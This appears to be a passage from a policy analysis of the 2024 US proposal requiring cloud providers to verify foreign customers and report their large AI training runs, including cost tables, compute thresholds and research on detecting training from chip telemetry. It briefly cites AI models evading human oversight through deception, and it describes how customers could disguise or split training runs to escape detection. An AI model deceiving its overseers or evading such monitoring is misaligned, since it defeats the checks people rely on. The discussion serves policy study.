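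Much of the concern was about privacy. American companies can move Europeans' personal data to the United States under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which depends on a finding by the European Commission that the United States protects the data adequately. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from several trade groups, warned that the new records could increase tensions over that finding, because foreign customers might think providers were collecting their data for American police. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted that the European Union would act against the rule and that France would use it to justify keeping American companies out of its market for trusted cloud services. Commerce had already replied to earlier privacy concerns that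 the relevant laws either did not protect the information or had exemptions that covered it.

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, the association, whose members include large cloud providers, warned that other governments might adopt similar rules and use them to identify dissidents, journalists and human rights workers who rent servers.

These critics were mostly American trade groups and policy organizations predicting how allies would react. Many of the groups' members sell cloud services abroad and would have borne the costs. Their predictions are plausible, since European courts had already struck down a data agreement because of American surveillance, but without a final rule they remain untested.

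The software trade group BSA (2024) suggested ways to distinguish between foreign customers. Commerce could exempt governments that posed little risk. For large AI models, the United States and its partners could agree that each developer would report to its own government and that the governments would share the information. A British developer would then report to the British government, which Britain would probably find more acceptable than having an American cloud company report the developer to the US government. The plan depends on trust between governments, so it would do little about a Chinese military contractor, and it would not help identify hackers.

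Sorting foreigners by country also causes disputes among allies. In January 2025, BIS issued a separate rule on exports of AI chips that sorted countries into tiers and put some European Union members in a less favored tier than others. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade group, objected that this split the EU's single market and asked for every member state to be in the top tier.

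## Asking every customer, verifying the foreign ones

A provider that has to identify its foreign customers must question every customer to find out which ones are foreign. Under the 2024 proposal, Americans would have started the same sign-up process as everyone else but would have been excused partway through. The text is unclear about how much information they would have had to provide by then.

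People often use "screening" for three separate acts. A provider collects details by asking a new customer for a name and address and storing the answers. It sorts customers by deciding who is a US person. It verifies a customer's identity by checking the answers against evidence, such as a passport or a credit agency's file.

A provider can collect customers' details and use them to sort US customers from foreign ones without verifying anything, though anyone can type a Denver address into a form. Verification doesn't always establish which group a customer belongs to, either. A French passport shows that its holder is French, but if she lives in Denver she is a US person under the proposal. A Colorado driver's license doesn't show citizenship, and its holder may have moved to Lyon since the state issued it.

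### What the program required

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. The Department of Commerce set minimum requirements and let providers adapt the rest to their size, products, customers and risks. A company that only resold capacity could adopt its supplier's program. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

Section 7.302 lists what a provider must obtain from each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner:

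- a full legal name or, for a company, every name under which it does business
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an e-mail address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use

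Because of the last item, the provider would keep recording a foreign customer's logins as long as the account existed. The text requires providers to obtain the whole list before opening an account, which is impossible for later logins. Commerce left out the national identification number, which Trump's order had included. Public comments had persuaded it that checking these numbers would be too burdensome and was unnecessary.

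The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce did not specify which documents would be good enough or define the other methods. If a company's identity remained in doubt, the provider would look into the people behind it, including whoever signed for the account. Commerce also asked the public whether to require particular checks for all prospective customers, such as confirming an e-mail address or a payment method.

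Suppose a design firm in Nairobi sends a registration certificate that the provider cannot confirm. The provider's written program would have to cover when to refuse such a customer, whether the firm could use a restricted or closely monitored account in the meantime, and when to close that account. The provider would also have to offer help to honest customers who failed the check and to people whose stolen details someone else had used. The proposal is inconsistent because it requires verification before an account opens but also sets terms for unverified customers who already have one. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow access before verification.

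The provider would have to keep the customer's details, a copy or description of any documents, the results of its checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancies. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce chose this period so that investigators could still get the records if they later suspected an account.

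### Certifications and foreign resellers

Identity records would stay with the provider until investigators obtained them through legal process. The provider would send Commerce a certification form, which does not require customers' names, when the program began and again every year. On the form, the provider would describe its methods for verifying customers and detecting attacks, state how many customers it had and list its foreign resellers. It would also report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and when it planned to resolve or close them.

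Commerce could require a provider to supply a copy of its program within ten days, assess how well the provider followed it and request an audit. According to Gibson Dunn, the required detail goes beyond the customer checks that BIS outlines for exporters and the Treasury outlines for sanctions compliance.

A US provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own customer identification program. The provider would collect the reseller's certification each year and pass it to Commerce. If the provider received evidence that the reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

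The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that resellers guard their customer lists and would lose business by handing them to a supplier. The identity rule does not clearly require this, since a foreign reseller would keep its own records and the certification form covers procedures and totals. But the coalition had a point about American companies, because an American reseller and its supplier both count as providers, and Commerce did not explain how they should divide the work when only the reseller knows the customer.

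### The exemption for policing abuse

A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce for an exemption if it had an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program." The provider would list warning signs, such as unusual account activity, suspicious identity documents or complaints from victims, then watch for them and respond, for example by suspending the account or notifying the police. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. Voluntary help with investigations would count in the provider's favor, as would membership in a group of companies that shared data on abuse.

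This approach depends much less on nationality. If an account begins attacking hospital networks, the warning sign is the same whether the customer is in Ohio or Belarus. An exempt provider could stop sorting customers for identity checks and watch every account, including Americans' accounts. It would still need to know which of the customers training large AI models were foreign, because the exemption does not cover training reports.

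The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted Commerce to make abuse programs the main approach. But CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both thought few companies would apply for the exemption on the proposed terms. The proposal set no deadline for the Secretary's decision, let the Secretary revoke an exemption at any time, and gave providers no right of appeal. The coalition added that a provider could hardly watch for suspicious identity documents without collecting such documents.

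The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) thought the arrangement was backward. It wanted clear, broad exemptions for responsible providers and extra duties for those that did too little about abuse. Commerce had reason to keep the power to revoke exemptions, since a provider's standards can slip, but it could still have promised notice and a hearing.

### What Americans would have had to provide

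The proposal's preamble, in which Commerce explains its plans, differs from the regulation itself on how to treat Americans. According to the preamble, providers would collect the minimum information from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. Section 7.302 of the regulation would require the full list of this information only from foreign customers. For everyone else, each provider would decide what it needed to ask to establish who was a US person.

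However, the same section requires "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. A later paragraph exempts an account from the remaining rules if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. The provider would do this with the same methods it uses to verify foreigners.

On the lightest reading, a florist in Denver who rents a server for her shop states that she is a US person and gives a Denver billing address, and the provider looks for anything that contradicts her. Under the preamble, she also supplies her telephone number, payment details and the rest of the list, but no proof. On the strictest reading, she must prove her identity as a florist in Lyon would, though the two-year record requirement would still apply only to the florist in Lyon.

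The preamble is the best evidence of what Commerce intended. In it, Commerce stated that providers would not have to verify the identity of US persons, and asked whether to require the secure deletion of data from accounts that only US persons own and can use. That question makes sense only if providers would collect some information on Americans and would not need to keep it. Commerce apparently wanted providers to determine which customers were American and then make no further checks on them.

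In practice, providers might have followed the strictest reading anyway and verified everyone out of caution. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that they would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, with no list of checks that Commerce would accept as sufficient. ITIF argued that the checks could work only if they covered everyone, because a foreign customer could otherwise avoid them by claiming to be American.

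CCIA and the coalition also used this point to attack the rule's legal basis. They argued that if providers had to verify everyone, Commerce would be regulating business between Americans, which IEEPA does not allow. The need to find foreign customers would justify a few questions at sign-up more easily than full verification.

Their other legal argument concerned a part of IEEPA that forbids the president to regulate the flow of information across borders, even indirectly. Commerce had defined IaaS broadly enough to include content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which relay internet traffic. The argument has some force for these services, whose main purpose is to carry information, but less for a rented server on which a customer trains a model or runs a payroll system.

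### One million new accounts

Checking only foreign customers takes less work, which is its main practical advantage. The Department of Commerce estimated that collecting and verifying one customer's information would take an employee about 20 minutes and cost $39. Suppose a provider opens one million accounts in a year and 30 percent of them belong to foreign customers. The table shows the work under three assumptions about Americans, using Commerce's figure of $118 for an hour of an operations manager's time.

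| Treatment of the 700,000 American accounts | Hours for Americans | Hours for foreign customers | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sorts them, with no staff time | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $11.8 million |
| An employee spends 5 minutes on each | about 58,000 | 100,000 | about 158,000 | $18.7 million |
| The provider verifies them like foreign customers | about 233,000 | 100,000 | about 333,000 | $39.3 million |

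Limiting verification to foreign customers saves the provider up to 233,000 hours, but each minute of due diligence per American account reduces that saving by nearly 12,000 hours. If due diligence takes as long as verification, the provider saves no time.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a way to limit the work of sorting US customers from foreign ones. Commerce would exempt services sold mainly to individuals and smaller businesses. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as a US person if the customer did any one of three things: signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address or certified being a US person. Software could apply this test instantly, but a foreign hacker could pass it by lying. More reliable sorting would require evidence that is harder to fake, and collecting it would take more time and intrude further on Americans.

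### Why Commerce's cost estimate was so wide

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover.

For the low estimate, Commerce counted a core group of 25 providers and assumed there were no American resellers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837. Commerce acknowledged that most of these firms probably did not resell cloud services, but it had no figures on how many did.

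It also assumed that some of the 25 core providers already had adequate programs, so only 20 would need to do the main work. The high estimate therefore has about 92 times as many firms doing that work, and each spends nearly seven times as much. A firm in the low estimate checks 100 new accounts and updates its program once a year, while a firm in the high estimate checks 1,000 and makes three longer updates. In the high estimate, firms spend slightly more on updating their written programs ($72.8 million) than on checking customers ($71.5 million).

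Neither estimate is likely to match the real market. The low one assumes the country's main cloud providers would check a total of 2,000 new accounts a year, for $77,880. The provider in the example above would spend about 150 times as much on its foreign customers alone. The high estimate includes many firms that don't rent out servers. Neither estimate has a separate line for the work of sorting American customers.

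The coalition argued that even the high estimate left out many affected companies. It preferred a Census category for hosting and data processing, which contained more than 17,000 establishments or firms. At the high estimate's cost per firm, 17,000 companies would spend about $1.6 billion a year. But that category also only roughly matches the set of companies that sell IaaS.

The coalition's criticism of the cost per firm is stronger. Commerce estimated that developing a program would take a company 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The member had a reason to estimate high, but Commerce's tables count only the time of managers and lawyers, and leave out engineers, software and any outside company hired to check documents.

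The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, far above Commerce's figure of $39. This comparison is less useful because a bank's review can involve much more than confirming an identity, such as investigating where the customer's money comes from.

Commerce did not estimate the benefits in dollars. It said it could not determine how many attacks had used rented American servers, though it was sure the potential costs were high. Its estimate of the government's own expenses was also unreliable, because it gave a total of $409,200 but the staff hours and pay rate it listed multiply to about $1 million.

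### What providers already checked

The program's cost would depend partly on what providers were already doing. Commerce believed that many already collected the required information, but commenters had told it in 2021 that providers normally required only an e-mail address and a means of payment. In 2024, the coalition similarly said that providers' systems collected at most what was needed for payments and invoices, and were not built to check identity documents or compare them with a live photograph. It also said that providers rarely asked companies about their beneficial owners.

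These accounts suggest that providers collected some of the listed details, verified few of them and had little reason to sort customers by the proposal's definition of a US person. A valid payment card shows that a customer can pay but does not establish who the customer is. The accounts come from the industry and are at least two years old. Some providers may have tightened their checks in 2025 and 2026, but no binding federal rule on cloud customer identification required them to.

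### Hackers who get past the checks

Critics doubted that better checks at sign-up would stop capable hackers, who can use stolen identities or take over other people's accounts. CCIA and ITIF both cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. According to ITIF, the group used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. CCIA noted that the group also hid its attacks behind hijacked devices such as routers. Hackers who use someone else's account or equipment don't have to sign up, so an identity check would not catch them.

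Commerce had heard similar doubts in 2021. It still considered identity records critical to fighting attacks, and one stated purpose of the program was to help investigators obtain them. It also expected providers to update their programs every year as hackers changed their methods. Many commenters had supported broad record-keeping for the same reason.

Records can be useful even if the name on them is false. If a hacker uses the same card, telephone number or internet address for several accounts, investigators can connect those accounts. But the proposal required these records only for foreign customers, so a hacker who successfully posed as an American would leave only the records the provider chose to keep. This gap weakens the best reply to the critics.

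Neither side had good data. ITIF complained that the government had published little about how hackers used American cloud services, almost a decade after declaring an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. It asked Commerce, if it went ahead with the checks, to set criteria in advance for judging whether they worked and to review the results. The proposal includes assessments of whether individual providers comply, but no review of whether the policy works.

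### Privacy

Identity checks also create new risks for honest customers. ITIF warned that many would have to send scans of identity documents, which hackers might try to steal from the providers. The coalition was concerned about people under repressive governments who use proxies and similar services to protect themselves. Some would avoid a service that asked for their real names and addresses, and a provider might have to turn away others whose identity it could not confirm.

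CCIA saw conflicts with privacy laws in sixteen American states and with the European principle that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. It also noted that the Justice Department was trying to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data away from hostile countries while Commerce was asking companies to gather more of it.

Commerce responded with safeguards that would require providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and show them only to employees who needed them. Providers could verify customers without documents. Commerce also asked whether newer technology could confirm identities while revealing less about the customer. These measures would reduce the harm from a theft but not remove the risk, because providers would still be storing information they had not previously collected.

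Limiting the rule to foreign customers protects Americans if companies follow the lighter reading of it, because hackers can't steal an American's passport scan from a provider that never asked for one. Foreign customers would not have this protection.

### Customers who go elsewhere

ITIF and the coalition expected some foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. ITIF pointed out that in countries without electronic identity systems, employees would have to examine documents by hand, remotely and in many languages, which could delay new accounts. The coalition thought business customers would be especially reluctant because they would have to disclose their owners and keep that information up to date.

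CCIA was worried about free services, such as protection against attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. The proposal covers free and trial offerings, and a company that earns nothing from an account may be unwilling to spend $39 checking its owner. CCIA predicted that providers would withdraw many of these services, leaving small businesses and charities less secure.

Commerce responded to concerns about cost by stressing that providers could design checks to suit their own business and ask more of riskier customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the proposal incorporated many of the comments from 2021, and dropping national identification numbers is one clear example. Even so, every foreign customer would have to supply all the listed information and be verified in some way, however low the risk.

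No one knows how many customers would leave. A large company that has spent years building on one provider's systems would find it expensive to switch, but someone renting a single server could switch in an afternoon. Checking only foreign customers puts the extra burden on people who may already have a provider in their own country, and it gives that provider a selling point. A rule for all customers would treat foreigners and Americans alike, but it would cost providers more and give Americans a reason to consider foreign providers too.

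## Reporting a foreign customer's large training run

Under section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal, a US provider that learned of a foreign person's deal to train a large enough AI model would have 15 days to tell the Department of Commerce who the customer was and how big the run would be. The provider would have to report even if nobody suspected the customer of wrongdoing. Identity records, by contrast, would stay with the provider until investigators asked for them.

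### Which models counted

The proposed reporting requirement applied to what the Department of Commerce called a "large AI model with potential capabilities" for use in "malicious cyber-enabled activity" (a "covered model"). A model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern." It also needed capabilities that could assist or automate part of a cyberattack. Commerce's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, tricking people into revealing passwords and spreading disinformation. Disinformation is an odd example, because the proposal defined malicious cyber-enabled activity as compromising computers, networks or the information on them, and a false news story does none of these.

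The phrase "dual-use foundation model" comes from the 2023 AI order, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. Biden gave three examples:

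- making it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities do not take a model out of the definition.

The last example has little to do with foreign hackers, because a model that deceives the people running it is dangerous no matter who rented the servers. But Commerce borrowed only part of the definition, since a model that could evade control but was useless for hacking would not be a covered model. It is also unclear whether the "technical conditions" of a dual-use foundation model include these dangers or only measurable features such as its size.

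A provider could hardly apply such a definition, because it would have to predict what an unfinished model could do. Commerce therefore planned to publish technical conditions in the *Federal Register*, cover any model that met them, and update them as the technology changed. It suggested that one condition might be the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but the proposal sets no number. Commerce intended to publish the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can issue without asking for comments first. Providers could have commented on the definition in 2024, but they would not have known which customers it covered.

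### The interim threshold

Biden's order included a test for Commerce to use until it set its own conditions. A model met the test if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

At the training speed used earlier, about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each Nvidia H100 chip, 10,000 chips need roughly 290 days to reach 10^26 operations and 100,000 need about 29 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a more cautious figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies about half as many useful operations per second from each chip.

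The cluster part of the test uses theoretical capacity, which is higher than actual throughput because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The table applies both parts of the test to customers who rent a whole cluster.

| H100 chips rented | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Theoretical operations per second | Does the run meet the interim test? |
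|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 290 days | 10^19 | No, the cluster is too small |
| 30,000 | about 96 days | 3 × 10^19 | No, the cluster is too small |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | about 10^20 | Borderline |
| 200,000 | about 14 days | 2 × 10^20 | Yes |

A customer could therefore train the same model on 30,000 chips in three months without triggering a report. The order applied the two thresholds separately to American developers, so they had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations whatever cluster they used. Biden did not explain why the test for foreign customers required meeting both.

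The result also depends on how one reads the test. If a customer rents 10,000 chips in a data center that links 150,000 together, the "cluster" might mean the rented chips or the whole installation. The order also does not specify a number format, and chips can perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format. On the 8-bit figure, 50,000 H100s would meet the test.

The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a little more training. If a start-up in Lyon downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to pre-train and fine-tunes it on eight rented chips, a condition based only on pre-training compute could make even that small job reportable. The interim test probably would not cover it, because eight chips fall far short of a large cluster.

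These thresholds might have changed before any final rule. In September 2024, BIS proposed a separate rule for developers that kept 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

### Four official examples

A provider would have to report a "covered transaction," meaning a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Commerce gave four examples.

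In the simplest reportable case, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's computers, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.

In another example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its computing infrastructure. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. Without this example, a provider might argue that it had made an investment and rented nothing. Such deals matter because, as *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) points out, cloud companies use credits to subsidize AI developers.

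Commerce also considered an American company that agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The planned model is too small to meet the reporting conditions, but after training begins, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's capabilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.

In the remaining example, an American company again trains a covered model for a foreign client, but on equipment in a building that a third company owns. The example requires the company doing the training to report, but not the building's owner.

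The proposal's examples of training a model for a client fit poorly with the rest of it, because only US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) have to report. IaaS lets customers run software of their choice, but a firm that trains a model to order and delivers the result may not offer that. Commerce apparently wanted to cover such firms, but the definition of a provider may leave them out.

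If the American firm rents its chips from a large cloud company, it is also unclear whether the cloud company must report the training run. The transaction is for a foreign person, which suggests the cloud company must report it if it knows about the client. But the exemption for American customers with American owners covers all the cloud rules, including the training report. The same conflict arises when a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary trains a model for its parent.

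### What a provider had to know

The duty to report depends on "knowledge," which Commerce defined as the export control regulations do. A company has knowledge of a fact if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials may infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards what it has learned or willfully avoids learning more. Asking a customer not to say what 100,000 chips are for would therefore not protect a provider.

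This standard is strict because it covers any transaction that could result in training a covered model. A Dutch company might rent 150,000 chips to run a finished chatbot. The provider has no reason to think the company will train anything, but knows the chips could train a very large model. Read literally, the rule requires the provider to report the rental. Commerce probably meant something narrower, since all its examples involve a plan to train a model.

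The proposal is less clear about how hard a provider must look for large training runs. In explaining the penalties, Commerce wrote that a provider would violate the rule by failing to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about. The annual certification form asks providers to describe the tools they use to detect these runs, so the department evidently expected some monitoring. But it set no minimum, and it asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted that providers themselves would have to determine whether a customer might be training one.

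### The report and its deadlines

In the report, the provider would identify the foreign person with much the same details as in the identity program. It would also name the "ultimate beneficial owner," a term the proposal does not define. It would then describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip
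- policies for storing model weights securely and controlling access to them
- security incidents in the past four years that led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or to other serious damage

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model without repeating the training, so knowing how well the weights are protected would help officials judge whether hackers might obtain a foreign developer's model. The list does not expressly include the model's purpose, its training data or the results of safety tests. BIS could request more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

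Commerce estimated that a report would take an average of 20 minutes. That may be enough time to copy out billing details, but a provider would not normally know about a customer's past security breaches. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers for this information, and customers would have reasons to leave out embarrassing incidents. The provider would still have to certify that the report was true, correct and complete, and file a correction within 15 days of learning that it was not.

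The initial 15-day period starts when the covered transaction occurs or when the provider has knowledge of it. Because the proposal defines "transaction" to include proposed deals, the period might start before the customer signs a contract.

US providers would have to make their foreign resellers report to them on the same 15-day schedule, and the providers would then have to pass each report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. If a reseller in Singapore learns two months into a rental that its customer is training a covered model, the reseller still has 15 days to report, but the US provider's 30 days have already passed. If a provider found that a reseller was failing to report, it would have to ask the reseller for proof of compliance and, if the problem continued, suspend the reseller's service.

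Providers exempt from the identity program would still have to file training reports. An exempt provider might never have collected the customer's ownership details or login history and would have 15 days to get them. It would also be exempt from the certification form, so Commerce would not routinely learn how the provider detected training runs.

### What providers can see without reading customers' data

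Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or training data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied company privacy policies to find out what providers could learn in other ways. The table summarizes their findings.

| Data | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records: number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
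| Measurements of the cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one job | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Measurements of each chip: how busy its processor and memory are | How much computing took place, and of what kind | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| The customer's code and data | What the model is and what it is learning | Providers do not normally look |

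A provider can use billing records to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. A customer who rents 40,000 H100s for 60 days could in theory perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold of 10^26. At 40 percent of theoretical capacity, a normal rate for training, the total is about 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. At 50 percent, it is just over 10^26. The provider needs measurements from the chips to tell these cases apart, and some providers already collect them to maintain their equipment.

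Even an accurate total of the computing a customer used doesn't show what it was used for. The same chips could have trained one large model or a hundred small ones, or run a finished model for paying users (inference). Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to stand out because tens of thousands of chips would stay almost constantly busy, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. They suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they were running and compare the answers with measurements of this activity.

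In 2024 there was little evidence on how well software could identify customers' AI work at scale. The paper by Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software identified the kind of work with about 95 percent accuracy, but researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. The paper warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

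A newer paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), reports better results. The researchers used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power use and memory in use, taken once a second. They recorded about 1,400 jobs on nine chip models and taught a program to recognize training. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time, without access to anyone's code or data. In one case they studied, a cloud customer tries to hide training from its provider and controls its own software, but not the provider's hardware or the system that takes the readings.

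The program mistook about 3 percent of other jobs for training, so if training is rare, most of its alerts could be false. If a provider has 1,000 large foreign rentals and 20 of them are training runs, a program with these error rates would flag nearly all 20, along with about 30 of the other 980. The provider could dismiss many of the false alerts by checking the size of the rental, or it could set the program to flag only clearer cases, which would miss more training runs.

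Outside observers may be able to detect training as well. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity going into a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a data center to conclude that an outside power meter could detect training in which all the chips work in step, and that hiding it would be expensive. The chips alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second, which leaves a regular rhythm in the building's power use. A cloud provider can take readings from its own chips, so these methods matter most when a regulator doesn't trust the data center's operator.

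### Where the evidence runs out

The most obvious difficulty is that a customer could disguise its training run. Rahman and Tajdari found that their program's accuracy fell considerably on the hardest disguised jobs. Disguise makes training slower and more expensive, so an ordinary foreign laboratory would have little reason to try it, but a hacker group or a company evading sanctions would have a strong reason. Like the identity checks, monitoring would therefore work best on the customers who worried officials least. The experiments also used machines with at most eight chips, so they do not directly show how the program would perform on a cluster of 100,000.

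A customer can also split a run between two providers so that neither sees a total above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues compared this to bank customers splitting a large deposit to avoid a reporting limit. They recommended that providers also track how fast a customer is computing, since a very high rate can reveal a large run before the total does. Tracking the rate helps only if each part of the run uses a large cluster.

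*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, partly because developers now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it is in use. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction. The model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work looks like inference from the outside. Commerce's definition counts all of this work as training, and a provider that looked only for the traditional pattern might undercount it.

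A provider also cannot tell from hardware data what a model will be able to do. It can estimate that a run will exceed 10^26 operations, but not whether the model will write malicious software or predict the weather, because power readings don't show this. With a threshold based on compute, the provider doesn't have to make that judgment, but officials would receive reports on harmless models and none on smaller dangerous ones.

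### The advice to wait for allies

Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported identity checks on foreign customers as an important first step. But they recommended that BIS delay the requirement to report training runs until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

They thought Commerce had made the reason for the identity checks clear but had not explained what the report was for. Commerce had not explained why officials should watch a model's training more closely than its use, when much of the harm depends on use. A hacker may not need to train anything, and criminals had already used Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released for download. They wrote that if BIS was worried about dangers other than hacking, it should name them.

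Allison and Triolo saw the rules as an attempt to deal with three problems at once: foreign hackers, Chinese companies that rented advanced chips they could not legally buy, and broader risks from the most capable AI models. Commerce had not given this explanation, which would account for its interest in training but also supports the complaint that its stated reason was incomplete. The emergency behind the rules also gave Commerce a legal motive to emphasize hacking.

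Feldgoise and Dohmen also found the definition too broad. By their reading, any model that can write code has the potential to help in a cyberattack, and most recent language models can write code. They considered a compute threshold the best available way to narrow the rule, despite its flaws. Officials would receive more reports than they could review if BIS set the threshold too low, and would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities if it was too high. BIS would also have to keep revising the threshold as developers found ways to train with less computing power.

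They argued for waiting because allies might object to American companies giving the US government information, possibly including trade secrets, about allied developers' models. Developers could also avoid the report by moving to non-American providers, or to the foreign subsidiaries of American ones, which the proposal didn't cover. BIS would then get no reports on the training runs it wanted to monitor, and American providers would lose business.

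There is some evidence that allies were concerned. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance." SIIA (2024), a software trade association, also warned that the proposal could undermine American efforts on international data transfers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted a separate rulemaking for each president's order.

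Allison and Triolo also make points that can be used in reply. The training report would at first affect only the handful of foreign companies that could afford such large runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, so those companies would have had few alternatives. Most of the important AI developers in friendly democracies had already promised to share information about their training with the US government voluntarily. If the United States acted first, a joint system could still follow.

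The market share argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider's share of all rentals is poor evidence of whether it has 100,000 connected chips available. The claim that acting first does no harm is also doubtful. Allison and Triolo themselves described how the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and then struggled to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Like the trade group BSA, they preferred that developers report to their own governments. Under their proposal, cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported.

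Waiting would have had a drawback too, since agreements among allies can take years and officials would have had no routine reports on foreign training runs in the meantime. The identity program would have only partly made up for this. Providers would have had verified records on their large foreign customers, but investigators would have needed a reason to ask for them.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave nearly the opposite advice in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024). It asked for a broader report that would also cover foreign customers whose work could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The group argued that the president would not need to declare a new emergency, because one over the spread of such weapons was already in force. It also wanted providers to submit a small random sample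 of cases each year, so officials could check whether the providers followed their written identity and abuse-prevention procedures.

The wider report would be harder to design than the sample. The 2023 AI order set a threshold for American developers of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of the general threshold. A customer with 1,000 H100s would reach it in about three days. A similar threshold for foreign customers would cover many more rentals, and providers would need to know whether the data was biological, which they can't learn from a bill or a power reading.

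## What the government could see of American customers

Under the 2024 proposal, an American company with American owners could have rented 200,000 chips in Virginia without its provider reporting anything to the Commerce Department. Officials would still have learned about the company if it trained a large enough model, because Biden had also told Commerce to collect reports directly from developers. The claim that domestic customers went unscreened is therefore right about providers' checks and about smaller American customers, but it was wrong about the largest American developers, at least until January 2025.

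### What developers and providers can each report

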